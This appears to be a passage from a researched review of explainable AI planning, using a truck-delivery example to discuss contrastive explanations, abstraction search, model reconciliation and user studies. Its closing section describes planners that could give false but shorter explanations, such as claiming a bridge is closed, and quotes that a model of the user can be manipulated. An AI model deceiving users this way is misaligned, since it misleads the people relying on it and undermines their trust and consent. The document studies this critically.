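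If random questions can improve a plan by a third, questions from an experienced dispatcher may do so too. Krarup and colleagues recommend that when the new plan is better, the system should tell the user and show where the improvement comes from. A system that always presented its original plan as the better one would give users bad advice in these cases.

The planner can also do badly on the altered problem. The user's suggestion then appears to have a higher cost than it does, and a plan the user worked out by hand might be better than either of the planner's. This is hard for a lay user to detect, because both plans are valid and the comparison looks exact. If the dispatcher has a complete plan in mind, calculating that plan's cost directly would be fairer. The program that checks whether plans are valid can do this, and Fox and colleagues propose using it to compare plans by measures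 the planner did not consider, such as total cost.

Waiting for an answer seems to be a smaller problem. For each of the 12 test problems, the typical question added less than four seconds to the time the planner needed to find a first plan, although one question added almost two minutes. The researchers also asked up to 12 questions in a row about each of 30 problems, adding a constraint with each question. For 20 of the problems, the planner could still find a plan within five minutes after the last question.

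### What users thought of the comparisons

Krarup and colleagues then tested their system on 20 volunteers, who imagined that they worked in Tom and Jerry's warehouse. The volunteers were in two groups of ten, and both groups could question the plan and see the new plan next to the original. For one group, the system also coloured the differences and highlighted the costs. Participants continued until they felt they understood the plan or no longer found the system useful.

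Participants then rated the explanations on a five-point satisfaction scale. The median was 4 with highlighting and 3 without it, which the researchers interpret as "somewhat agree" that the explanations were satisfying and neutral, respectively. (They describe 1 as the strongest agreement, but this doesn't fit their reading of the scores and is presumably a slip.) Participants with highlighting also asked more questions, 5.1 on average compared with 3.7, and spent about three minutes longer with the system.

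This is evidence for highlighting the differences, but it can't show how much model restriction itself helps, because everyone received a second plan. The researchers report that the difference in satisfaction was highly significant, but their figures appear to treat each person's several answers as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The participants were also not typical lay users, since eight were engineers or software developers and ten were students, researchers or assistant professors.

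The study also did not test whether participants understood the plan correctly. Someone could be pleased with a comparison and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example that Tom is slower than Jerry.

The written comments, which came only from the group with highlighting, are more informative than the scores. Participants liked seeing how a change affected the plan, and one said it was "great to compare plans and see what makes the difference". But several wanted the reason as well. One asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another for "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". One suggested giving the answer as a sentence instead, and another suggested a picture of what the robots were doing.

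Krarup and colleagues accept this criticism. Their system highlights the actions that differ but leaves users to work out why the difference affects the cost. They suggest a better answer would follow the chain of causes through each plan and leave out what the two plans share.

### What robotics experts want to know

Specialists have similar complaints. Brandão and colleagues surveyed 29 experts in motion planning, which works out the exact path and joint movements that take a robot from one position to another. Most were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and their median experience was four years.

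When asked for typical reasons why a planner fails or produces an odd movement, the experts surveyed mostly talked about the method, such as too little computing time or a badly chosen setting. When asked which explanations would be useful, they talked more about the problem the robot had to solve, such as a cluttered room or an object just out of reach. They also suggested pictures, such as one showing where the path a user expected would hit something.

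Many of the experts would explain a failure by removing or relaxing a limit and running the planner again. Model restriction adds a requirement instead, but both methods reveal what matters by changing the problem. The researchers used this approach to produce example explanations and asked the experts to criticise them.

In one example, a robot took an unexpected path around a table to reach a shelf. The explanation was that it would have found the expected path if given more than 30 seconds of computing time. Three experts wanted to know why that path took longer to find, and one said that running time is "usually a symptom, not a cause". Another explanation was only that the robot's path to a washing machine had a lower cost than the alternative. Experts wanted the details behind the total, such as whether turning the robot's base had a lower cost than moving it. A dispatcher who learns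 only that one plan takes 35 minutes and the other 25 could also object that the details behind the totals are missing.

In another example, a robot failed to reach its target. The explanation was that it could not satisfy its limits on speed, position and collisions all at once, but would have succeeded if the speed limit were removed and the target were moved 15 centimetres. Three experts wanted to know why the limits conflicted. Someone else suggested saying how far the target was beyond the arm's reach, which would be easier to picture. Two experts worried about how much to include, since many different sets of changes may make a problem solvable.

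Seven of the 29 wanted explanations to suggest what to change. For the delivery problem, such an explanation might be "T1 could do this in 25 minutes if it had refrigeration". This would help a manager deciding whether to buy a refrigeration unit, but not a dispatcher who has to send a truck out now.

The experts were mainly interested in finding faults in their own software, so their answers are weak evidence of what lay users need. One of them thought the explanation about the cost of the washing-machine path would be useful to a new user but trivial to an expert. However, the warehouse volunteers had also asked for reasons and pictures, which suggests that not only specialists want them.

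### Later work on new plans and descriptions

Some later research deals with poor alternatives and unexplained failures. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the method to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a car that accelerates between one command and the next. Users can also ask why an action occurs as often as it does, or whether the plan could be shorter. After finding a first alternative, Sarwar's web tool keeps adjusting the model and planning again to look for one that competes with the original plan, which gives the user's suggestion a fairer test.

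For cases where the planner finds no plan, Sarwar proposes a separate check that tries to prove that none exists. The check examines the system's behaviour only up to a set bound, so it cannot settle every case. When it succeeds, the user learns that no plan exists within that bound, not just that the planner failed to find one.

*Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) addresses how to describe the comparison in words. It develops an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a program can reason with, to represent the characteristics of plans and how one plan compares with another. With this vocabulary, a system could tell the dispatcher that the T1 plan takes ten minutes longer and reaches the butcher first, instead of showing two lists with no action in common. The dispatcher would still need to know that T1 cannot use the faster route because the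 meat would spoil on the way.

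## Finding the cause of the difference between two plans

When a dispatcher asks why the planner chose T2 rather than T1, model restriction produces a T1 plan that takes 35 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for the T2 plan. Pointing out that T1 takes a longer route only describes the second plan. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, give an extreme example of a description offered as an explanation: "the car stopped because it ground to a halt".

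Neither plan includes the cause of the difference, which is that the meat would spoil on the shorter route. A program therefore can't find the cause by comparing the two lists of actions, and has to go back to the planning model. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2024), Krarup, Coles and colleagues proposed doing this with a program that removes a condition from the planning problem, plans again and checks whether the difference has gone.

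### Removing a condition and planning again

An abstraction is a version of the planning problem with some condition or limit removed. Every valid plan remains valid, and new ones may become possible, so the cost of the best plan can fall but cannot rise. Model restriction adds a requirement, so it has the opposite effect.

For the question about T1, the method works like this:

1. The program starts with two problems. The best plan for the original problem takes 25 minutes. In the restricted problem, T1 must deliver the meat, and the best plan takes 35.
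2. It removes one condition from both problems, such as the rule that unrefrigerated meat spoils after 21 minutes.
3. It plans again for both. T1 can now go to the grocer first and finish in 25 minutes. The best plan for the original problem still takes 25.
4. It compares the new costs. The gap has shrunk from ten minutes to zero, so the spoilage limit is a cause of the difference.
5. If a gap remains, it tries other conditions, then pairs of conditions, then larger combinations.

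Removing the condition from both problems keeps the comparison fair. Suppose the program allowed a second driver only when T1 had to carry the meat. T1 could go straight to the butcher while another truck served the grocer, and the job would take 20 minutes. T1 would then look better than T2 only because its plan had a second driver.

The program can remove a fact from the whole model or only from the preconditions of actions. It can also remove an action's fixed duration, or let an event such as the meat spoiling happen at any time instead of a set time. It never removes the user's own requirement, since "The T1 plan is longer because you asked for T1" would not help anyone.

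### Measuring how much a condition explains

Krarup and colleagues use two measures to compare abstractions. The degree of convergence is the fraction of the original gap that removing the condition closes. The degree of perturbation is the change in the original plan's cost, as a fraction of that cost.

As before, Π is the original problem, φ is the user's requirement and *c*\* is the cost of the best plan. If Π′ is the original problem with the condition removed, then:

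convergence = 1 − [*c*\*(Π′ × φ) − *c*\*(Π′)] / [*c*\*(Π × φ) − *c*\*(Π)]

perturbation = [*c*\*(Π) − *c*\*(Π′)] / *c*\*(Π)

For the spoilage limit, convergence is 1 − (25 − 25)/(35 − 25) = 1, and perturbation is (25 − 25)/25 = 0. The table gives the same calculation for other conditions. These figures were calculated by adding up the driving times by hand and do not come from the researchers.

| Condition removed | Best plan overall | Best plan if T1 delivers the meat | Convergence | Perturbation |
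|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 min | 35 min | – | – |
| Spoilage limit | 25 min | 25 min | 1 | 0 |
| Weight limit on the bridge | 25 min | 35 min | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of one driver | 20 min | 20 min | 1 | 0.2 |
| All driving times | 0 min | 0 min | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows why convergence is not enough. If driving took no time, every truck would be equally fast, but the dispatcher would learn nothing about T1. Adding a second driver is a more reasonable suggestion, and a manager might want to hear it. But it changes the best plan as well as the T1 plan, so it is a worse answer to a question about today's choice.

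### When the suggested truck cannot do the job

If the dispatcher asks about T3, there is no second plan to compare. T3 is too heavy for the bridge, so it would have to go through the grocer, leaving the meat unrefrigerated for 25 minutes.

Without a second plan there is no second cost, so Krarup and colleagues set the original gap to the cost of the existing plan plus γ, a number larger than the cost of any plan the planner might find. With γ = 1,000, the gap for T3 is 1,025.

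Removing the bridge's weight limit lets T3 reach the butcher in 20 minutes and the grocer in 35. T3 is still ten minutes slower than T2, so the weight limit explains only part of the difference. The measured convergence is 1 − 10/1,025, or about 0.99, which makes the explanation look almost complete. With γ = 100 it would be 0.92, so when a suggestion is impossible, a partial score depends heavily on the choice of γ. It would be clearer to tell the dispatcher that T3 could do the job without the weight limit, but would take ten minutes longer than T2.

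Removing the spoilage limit instead gives T3 a 25-minute plan, with a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0, so the spoilage limit is the better explanation by these measures. But a dispatcher who hears only that the meat would spoil may reasonably ask why T3 doesn't use the bridge, as T1 would. A fuller answer is that T3 is too heavy for the bridge and the meat would spoil on the only other route. This answer includes two conditions, even though removing one of them closes the gap.

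### Too many possible causes

In 2024, Krarup and colleagues tested the search on a simpler delivery problem without T3 or the weight limit. The program tried 585 combinations of 21 abstractions, and 489 of them closed the gap, counting two plans as equal if they differed by less than two minutes.

Some of these were strange. The first one the program found removed the fact recording which truck a package was in, so T2 could stay at the depot and keep the meat cold while T1 delivered it. The program ranked this among its eight best results, along with removing the spoilage limit. But no dispatcher would accept "refrigeration only works on meat inside the truck" as the reason T1 is slower.

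Even sensible causes can tie on both measures. For example, "T1 has no refrigeration" and "the meat spoils after 21 minutes" each account for the whole ten minutes. The better choice depends on what the dispatcher already knows. Someone who thinks T1 is refrigerated needs to be told that it isn't, while someone new to the job may need to be told how quickly the meat spoils.

The program also reported its results in planning notation, so someone would still have to turn "remove the event that makes the meat stop being fresh at minute 22" into a sentence such as "T1 takes ten minutes longer because the meat would spoil on the shorter route".

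### How people explain the difference

The delivery problem comes from a 2026 study in which Krarup and colleagues set out to find which causes people would choose. They recruited 20 adults online, including engineers, a carer and a therapist. The other tasks were about a satellite photographing planets and stars, a settlement building houses, and a rover collecting samples. For each task, participants saw the best plan and two requirements that made it slower or impossible. They then explained in their own words why each requirement had that effect.

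Participants wrote 160 explanations of between 7 and 88 words. The researchers classed 123 as causal and 37 as descriptive. Two researchers classified the answers independently and agreed on 89 per cent of them. In the satellite task, for example, one requirement led to a plan that used two instruments instead of one. One participant described the difference, writing that "more steps are involved as two instruments are being used". Another gave a cause, saying that the required instrument could take only one of the two types of image.

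The researchers then looked for the conditions that each explanation mentioned, removed them from the planning model and planned again. They found at least one abstraction in 151 of the 160 explanations. This is weaker evidence that people think in abstractions than it appears, because the researchers counted any mention of a relevant property of the task as an abstraction, even in a descriptive answer. It is hard to explain a plan without mentioning such a property.

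The results of removing the conditions are more informative. The 151 explanations contained 265 abstractions, of which 159 (60 per cent) closed the gap fully, 58 closed part of it, and 48 were irrelevant.

According to the researchers, 127 of the 159 (79.9 per cent) also left the original plan's cost unchanged. That share is uncertain, because the labels in their full list of abstractions add up to 144. The list also includes "longer travel time" in this group, which fits only if they shortened the driving times selectively, since making all driving instantaneous would shorten the original plan too.

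The researchers had expected people to give a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations contained just one abstraction. The other 80 contained two to five. The answers about T3 suggest why. The 20 participants mentioned 42 abstractions, and the most common was that T3 was too heavy, which appeared in 16 explanations. Ten explanations mentioned that the meat would spoil, and ten that T3 was unrefrigerated. Many people seem to have given both weight and spoilage as reasons, although removing the spoilage limit alone closes the gap.

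Participants were also sometimes wrong about the cause. More than half of the irrelevant abstractions came from one question about the satellite, where people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do this during other tasks, so the extra steps did not delay the plan. A system that copied human explanations without checking them would repeat this mistake.

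The study supports using the planning model to find out why two plans differ. About 81 per cent of what participants wrote, measured by length, came from sources other than the two plans, such as the task description and their own reasoning.

### Making the search faster

Krarup, Coles and colleagues used these results to guide the search in a companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026). Their program ignores the order in which it removes conditions. Once a combination closes the gap, it does not try larger combinations that include the same conditions. It also drops a combination if the user's suggestion has become better than the original plan was, because removing more conditions could only take the problem further from the real one.

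This preference for small combinations makes the search easier, but the study gives it little support, since more than half of the explanations contained several abstractions. For T3, the program would stop at the spoilage limit and never add the weight of the truck.

The researchers also tried three ways of deciding which abstraction to test next. The fastest was to start with those that changed the fewest actions in the original plan. On standard test problems, this method found the first abstraction that closed the gap in an average of 218 seconds, compared with 323 seconds for a search without guidance. Finding one that also left the original plan's cost unchanged took 327 seconds, compared with 429.

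In the 2024 tests, finding a first explanation took between 20 seconds and almost three hours. The researchers suggested that such a wait might be acceptable to ground teams, who usually take several hours to plan one day of a rover's activities, but even five minutes is a long time for a dispatcher with a truck waiting. Planning takes up most of the time, because the program has to solve two planning problems for each combination it tests. The tests used random requirements, some of which needed several abstractions to make a plan possible, so real users' questions might be easier or harder to answer.

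If the planner fails to find T1's new 25-minute plan after the spoilage limit is removed, the program will wrongly treat the limit as irrelevant. The perturbation measure can also penalise harmless simplifications. Suppose every truck needs a five-minute safety check before it leaves. Omitting the check would shorten the original plan from 30 minutes to 25, a perturbation of 0.17, although the truck and the route would stay the same. Krarup and colleagues suggest measuring simplification separately from changes that damage the plan.

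Some users, like some of the robotics experts, would rather know what to change. For them, *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) proposes searching for the smallest changes to a planning problem that would allow a plan with the properties they want.

### Whether these explanations help

Participants in the 2026 study wrote explanations, but nobody tested whether those explanations helped anyone else. The companion paper acknowledges that an explanation may resemble a human one and still not satisfy people.

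Gyevnar and colleagues included this step in their work on self-driving cars. They asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animations, then had 382 others rate the explanations. In one animation, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. An explanation that it was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. People wrote both explanations, so sounding human is not enough to earn a high rating.

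The raters also preferred explanations written to give the car's reasons for acting over those written to say what would have made it act differently. But in Celar and Byrne's (2023) *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants found "if" explanations of an AI system's decisions more satisfying than "because" explanations. An "if" explanation might say that a driver would have been under the alcohol limit if they had drunk less. *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* reports that people also made more accurate decisions with "if" explanations, but only when the AI system was right.

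A system could explain the spoilage limit in any of these ways:

- T1 takes longer because the meat would spoil on the short route.
- If the meat kept for 25 minutes, T1 would be as fast as T2.
- The planner chose T2 to keep the meat cold on the short route.

The two sets of preferences may differ because judging a driver's alcohol level takes a simple rule, while driving a car involves several goals and other people's behaviour. Delivery plans have something in common with both tasks, so a company would have to test the wording on its own dispatchers.

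Explanations modelled on human ones can also fail to help. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested explanations built from an agent's goals, beliefs and preferences, the terms people use to explain their own actions. The 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Neither full explanations nor shorter ones focused on a specific alternative (the foil) produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident than people given none that the system had acted correctly. The shorter explanations led to more trust than the full ones, which is some support for leaving out conditions that don't affect the difference between the plans.

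A user who trusts an explanation may not have understood the cause. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested understanding more directly, though with classification rules instead of plans. Their 99 participants read explanations of why certain flowers, mushrooms and cacti belonged to a category, then classified new examples without help. People whose explanations grouped equivalent details, such as "water or mud", made fewer mistakes than those who saw every detail, but the groups did not differ in how useful they said the explanations were.

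A similar test for the delivery problem could be to ask a dispatcher what would happen if a new road cut the drive from the grocer to the butcher from 15 minutes to 10. T1 could then reach the butcher through the grocer in 20 minutes, just before the meat spoiled, and would be as fast as T2. The dispatcher could work this out from knowing about the spoilage limit, but not from knowing only that T1 takes a longer route.

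## Correcting a user's mistaken picture of the situation

Knowing about the spoilage limit helps the dispatcher only if their other beliefs about the situation match the planner's model. If they believe T2 has no refrigeration, the limit will make the plan seem even worse than before.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to work out which facts a user needs. The method, called model reconciliation, compares the planner's model of a problem with the user's, which may contain different starting facts, goals, costs or rules about actions. An explanation is a set of changes to the user's model that makes the planner's plan the best one there too. Model restriction, by contrast, answers questions about alternatives and works even when the user and the planner agree on the facts.

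### What the explanation has to achieve

As before, Π is the planner's model and *c*\* is the cost of the best plan in a model. Let *U* be the user's picture, and let *c*(π, *U*) be the cost that plan π has in it. If π would not work in that picture, its cost there is infinite. The user needs an explanation when the plan is the best in the planner's model but not in theirs:

*c*(π, Π) = *c*\*(Π), but *c*(π, *U*) > *c*\*(*U*)

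Now let *E* be a set of changes to the user's picture, and *U* + *E* the picture after those changes. The explanation is complete if

*c*(π, *U* + *E*) = *c*\*(*U* + *E*)

Once the user accepts the changes to their picture of the situation, they can find no better plan than the planner's. Chakraborti and colleagues also require that the program add something to the user's picture only if the planner's model contains it, and remove something only if the planner's model does not.

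Showing that the plan would work is not always enough. Suppose the dispatcher thinks that T2 has no refrigeration and that the bridge is much faster than it is. Once they learn that T2 is refrigerated, they will accept that the plan is possible but still expect T2 to use the bridge.

### A map with three differences

Take a dispatcher who knows all about the trucks but has an old road map. It differs from the planner's map in three places:

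| Road | Dispatcher's map | Planner's map |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to butcher, over the bridge | 8 min | 20 min |
| Depot to grocer | 11 min | 10 min |
| Depot to butcher, by the ring road | 30 min | closed |

Both maps give 15 minutes between the grocer and the butcher. The planner sends T2 to the grocer first, which takes 25 minutes on its map. On the dispatcher's map, that route takes 11 + 15 = 26 minutes and going to the butcher first takes 8 + 15 = 23, so the planner seems to have wasted three minutes.

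If the dispatcher learns that the bridge route takes 20 minutes, their estimate for going to the butcher first rises to 35 minutes, and the planner's route becomes the best. They still think the planner's route takes 26 minutes instead of 25, but that error does not affect the choice. If they learned only the correct time for the drive to the grocer, they would estimate 25 minutes for the planner's route and 23 for going to the butcher first, so they would still object. Marking the ring road as closed on their map would change nothing, because they never expected T2 to use it.

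### Choosing which facts to include

Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation. The table applies them to the road map.

| Explanation | What the dispatcher hears | Always justifies the plan? | Always survives later corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every difference (model patch) | All three corrections | Yes | Yes |
| Differences in the plan's own actions (plan patch) | The drive to the grocer takes 10 minutes | No | No |
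| Smallest sufficient set (minimally complete) | The bridge route takes 20 minutes | Yes | No |
| Smallest lasting set (minimally monotonic) | The bridge route takes 20 minutes | Yes | Yes |

The plan patch includes a fact the dispatcher does not need. It omits the fact about the bridge, which they do need, because the plan never uses the bridge. Users often object because they have a mistaken belief about the alternative, so a program that examines only the chosen plan can miss that belief.

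On this map, the smallest sufficient explanation is also a lasting one. Chakraborti and colleagues use a robot called Fetch to show that this is not always so. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, and a single action, "tuck", does both. The user thinks that the robot can move in any posture and that tucking affects only the arm, so the tuck looks like a wasted step. Telling the user that the robot cannot move with its arm out is enough to justify the tuck.

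Later the user learns that the robot must also lower its torso. They still believe that tucking leaves the torso where it is, so they now expect a separate crouching step, and the plan they had accepted looks wrong again. A lasting explanation would have included two other facts, that the robot must crouch before moving and that tucking makes it crouch. The plan would then remain the best one whatever else the user learned about the robot. A company whose dispatchers see a new plan every day has more reason to give the longer explanation than one whose customers ask a single question.

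To find the smallest sufficient set, the program starts from the user's picture and tries one correction, then two, and so on, planning again each time. To find a lasting set, it starts from the planner's model and looks for the largest group of differences it can safely leave uncorrected. Either search can be slow. On a block-stacking problem, finding the smallest sufficient set took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

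The number of corrections the user is spared also varies. When the researchers put ten random errors into the user's picture of block-stacking and rover tasks, a sufficient explanation took one to three corrections and a lasting one took one to five. In a delivery task with five errors, both kinds of explanation had to correct four or all five. Random errors may also not resemble the mistakes that people make.

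Counting facts is a crude way to choose between explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues note in their survey that there is often more than one smallest set, and that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

### Tests in a search-and-rescue task

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested these ideas with a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside. The commander has the original floor plan, but rubble has since blocked some paths and others have opened up.

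In the first study, 22 people played the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw the true map, the commander's map and the planned route, and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that the route was correct and the best available. The 12 people given no further instructions mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other 10 were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest set of corrections that would suffice.

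So people do not seem to give minimal explanations by default, at least when the list of differences is short and nobody is in a hurry. But they can give minimal explanations when asked, which is some evidence that the idea makes sense to people without training in planning.

Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words. Some compared the route with a particular alternative or worked out the costs. Others did not mention that rubble had disappeared from the robot's path, reasoning that a commander who had already seen the robot get through would work this out. Leaving this out shortens an explanation given after the event, but it would not help a commander who has to approve the route beforehand.

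In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was the best or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which took the form of corrections to their map. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for an explanation. They could pass without losing points. Accepting an unworkable plan would have lost them 400 points, but the set contained none. Players received $10 plus up to $10 more for a high score, so they had good reason to think about their answers.

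Most players who asked for an explanation judged the plan correctly, even on maps where a plan patch could show only that the route would work, not that it was the best. So players were not treating every explanation as proof. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how many players would have judged correctly from the map alone. The robot also never proposed a plan that players should have distrusted. A later section covers how to measure trust. Both groups of participants were young and unlike a dispatcher with twenty years on the road. The researchers recruited the first group by emailing students, and the second group were aged 19 to 31.

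### Choosing the plan the user already expects

A planner can sometimes do what the user expects instead of explaining its plan. It looks for a plan that works in its own model and is as close as possible to the best plan in the user's picture. Researchers call such a plan explicable. For the dispatcher with the old map, this means sending T2 over the bridge to the butcher first. The dispatcher would expect the job to take 23 minutes, but it would take 35.

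There are also compromises, in which the planner corrects some of the user's mistakes and works around the rest. The second search-and-rescue study included all three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Expected by the user | 16 | 0 |

Avoiding explanations altogether nearly tripled the cost. The three averages come from different mixes of maps, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

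To choose between the options, a developer has to decide how much extra cost, α, to accept to spare the user one fact. The average totals are 5.5 + 2.5α for explaining everything, 8.5 + α for compromising and 16 for doing what the user expects. The robot should explain everything if α is below 2, compromise if it is between 2 and 7.5, and do what the user expects only if it is higher. The right value probably differs between people. When plans looked wrong on their maps, some players asked for an explanation almost every time and others seldom did, with few in between.

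Players still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their own map. The researchers attributed this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of working out the best route by hand. The second reason is a problem for model reconciliation in general, because the method assumes that a user with the right facts will reach the right conclusion. The dispatcher who learns the true time for the bridge still has to add up the two routes, which nobody could do by hand with twenty stops.

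An expected plan also leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. This may be harmless if the user will never see the planner again. But a dispatcher who still believes the bridge takes eight minutes will promise customers delivery times that the trucks can't meet.

### Pictures and text

Planning researchers have often presented corrections in text close to the planner's own notation, which is hard for newcomers to read. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) presents them visually instead. One part of the screen shows trucks, aeroplanes and a package moving between places. Another shows the conditions that each action needs, with colours for those that are wrong or missing.

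The researchers tested it online on a delivery problem with two cities. They gave all users a false description so that they would know what the users believed. Some users read that aeroplanes could fly between any two places, when they could fly only between hubs. Others read the wrong starting location for the package. Everyone first had to make a plan that worked under the false description, and the researchers kept only those who succeeded. These users then received the correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to repair their plans.

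| | Pictures (87 people) | Text (83 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Repaired the plan correctly | 70.1% | 62.7% |

The difference in understanding was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the difference in repaired plans was not (p = 0.303). The picture group also saw the explanation in words, so the comparison is between text with pictures and text alone.

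The study gives little evidence that these pictures help people without technical training. Kumar and colleagues report that the pictures helped people with a computer science background most. Of these people, 80.0 per cent repaired their plans with pictures and 58.5 per cent with text. Subtracting them from the published totals leaves 57 people who had pictures and 42 who had text. About 65 per cent of the picture group and 67 per cent of the text group repaired their plans, and the groups' average scores on the questions were about 5.4 and 5.2 respectively.

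Users who understood a correction did not always manage to apply it. Eleven users answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still failed to repair their plans. The researchers attribute these failures to typing errors, but some of these users may instead have known the new fact without seeing how it affected their plans.

### Finding out what the user believes

Nobody has a record of the dispatcher's beliefs, though the original method assumes one exists. The search-and-rescue studies gave users a map and VizXP planted a mistake, so neither had to find out what users believed. If the program guesses those beliefs wrongly, it may correct an error the user never made and miss the real one.

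In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe several replies. A program can estimate the user's picture of the situation from the alternative they propose. If the dispatcher asks, "Why not go to the butcher first?", they may think that the bridge is fast. Or they may have promised the butcher an early delivery, in which case the driving time would not answer their question. Krarup and colleagues point out that such preferences could count as part of the user's model, though the program would then have to estimate those too.

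The program can also prepare for several possible pictures at once. If the dispatcher is wrong about either the bridge or T2's refrigeration, and the program cannot determine which, it can mention both. The dispatcher then hears one fact they already knew, which is a minor drawback. The same method can produce one explanation for a group of people with different misconceptions. However, as the number of possible pictures grows, the explanation gets closer to the full list.

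A program can also work without an explicit picture of the user. If someone first collects examples of which facts make people accept a step as reasonable, the program can learn to predict this and choose which facts to present accordingly.

More recently, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, estimate a user's beliefs during a conversation. Their program starts with a list of possible pictures, all equally likely, and adjusts the probabilities after each argument. Suppose there are four pictures of the delivery problem, two of which include a fast bridge. Each starts at 0.25. If the dispatcher's remarks make the program 90 per cent sure that the dispatcher believes there is a fast bridge, the two pictures with the bridge rise to 0.45 each and the other two fall to 0.05 each. The program also learns how each person's stated confidence translates into probabilities,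 since people tend to exaggerate small chances and play down large ones.

In one study, 184 people argued with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. After each round they ranked four views of the venue, and the program tried to predict the ranking. It generally did better than earlier methods for modelling people in an argument. But participants chose their counterarguments from lists of three, and there were only four views to rank. A dispatcher's beliefs about roads, trucks and customers would be much harder to list. The researchers name planning as a future application.

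*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) considers how to use such an estimate. It measures understanding by the distance between the robot's model and the user's idea of that model, and aims to close that distance with as few statements as possible.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, avoid building a full picture of the user. Their robot arm is mounted on a wheelchair and helps people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model picks out the object and the action and compares them with the robot's own records, in this order:

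1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it in fact do what the user wants already?
3. Has it seen the object in the room?
4. Is some condition for the action missing, or has nobody taught the robot the action?

A user might ask why the robot cannot pour into the green mug. The robot finds that it must first be holding a bottle or flask and that, according to its records, it is not. The question reveals enough about the user's beliefs for the robot to give a useful answer. This works for questions about what the robot can't do, but a dispatcher who asks why one possible route is better than another reveals much less about what they believe.

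### When the planner is wrong

The formal condition treats every difference between the program's picture and the user's as the user's mistake. If T2's refrigeration broke down this morning and only the dispatcher knows, the program will "correct" the dispatcher by stating that T2 is refrigerated.

That is still useful if the dispatcher can disagree. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a user might respond by trying to change the robot's model instead of their own. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account in which the user can correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. The account distinguishes what is true from what the agent knows, and covers agents with false beliefs.

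Besch and colleagues designed their robot so that users can correct its record of the scene. A user who hears that the microwave is closed can reply that it is open, and the robot updates its record. If the robot has missed an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or add the object because the user says it is there. But users can correct only facts about the current scene. Teaching the robot a new skill or kind of object usually takes an expert.

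Letting a delivery company's dispatchers overwrite the planner's model is also risky, because a dispatcher who wrongly believes, from an old map, that a bridge takes eight minutes to cross would be just as sure as one who is right. A sensible system would ask how the dispatcher knows, or check a recent trip, before replanning every route.

### Explanations that work although they are false

The program could falsely tell the dispatcher with the old map that the bridge is closed. The dispatcher would then see no route better than the planner's, so this explanation would satisfy the condition as well as the truth would. Only the separate rule that every change must agree with the planner's model excludes the false explanation.

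A lie can even be shorter than an honest explanation. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a rescuer who takes a winding path because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. To justify the path honestly, the rescuer has to report every blockage. Falsely saying that a particular door is blocked would justify it in one sentence. A program that looked for the shortest explanation, without the rule that it must be true, would choose the lie with no intention to harm anyone. As Kambhampati told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it".

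Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people what they thought of such behaviour. In one group a human made the false statement to another human, in another a robot made it to a human, and in the third a human made it to a robot. People were fairly tolerant of the lie about the door, especially when it was told to a robot (about 60 per cent approved). Once they heard that the teammate would probably find out, only lying to the robot still met with approval. Opinions split into two camps across all the scenarios, so there was no consensus a developer could appeal to. People were also reacting to an imagined emergency, where saving a few seconds might matter more than it does in a depot.

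Participants were much happier with a simplified statement that was true. The rescuer could say that the two halves of the upper floor no longer connect, instead of listing the rubble. When the teammate was human, only 15 per cent of participants objected to this, even though the rescuer had not reasoned in those terms when choosing the path. A developer who wants a shorter explanation can therefore look first for a true summary.

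Chakraborti and Kambhampati also compare the problem with medicine, where doctors once withheld bad news and prescribed placebos for the patient's own good. Placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and they lose that trust as they learn of the practice. A dispatcher who sees a truck cross the "closed" bridge would similarly lose trust in the planning system. False explanations also undermine consent, since a user who approves a plan for a false reason has not agreed to the real one.

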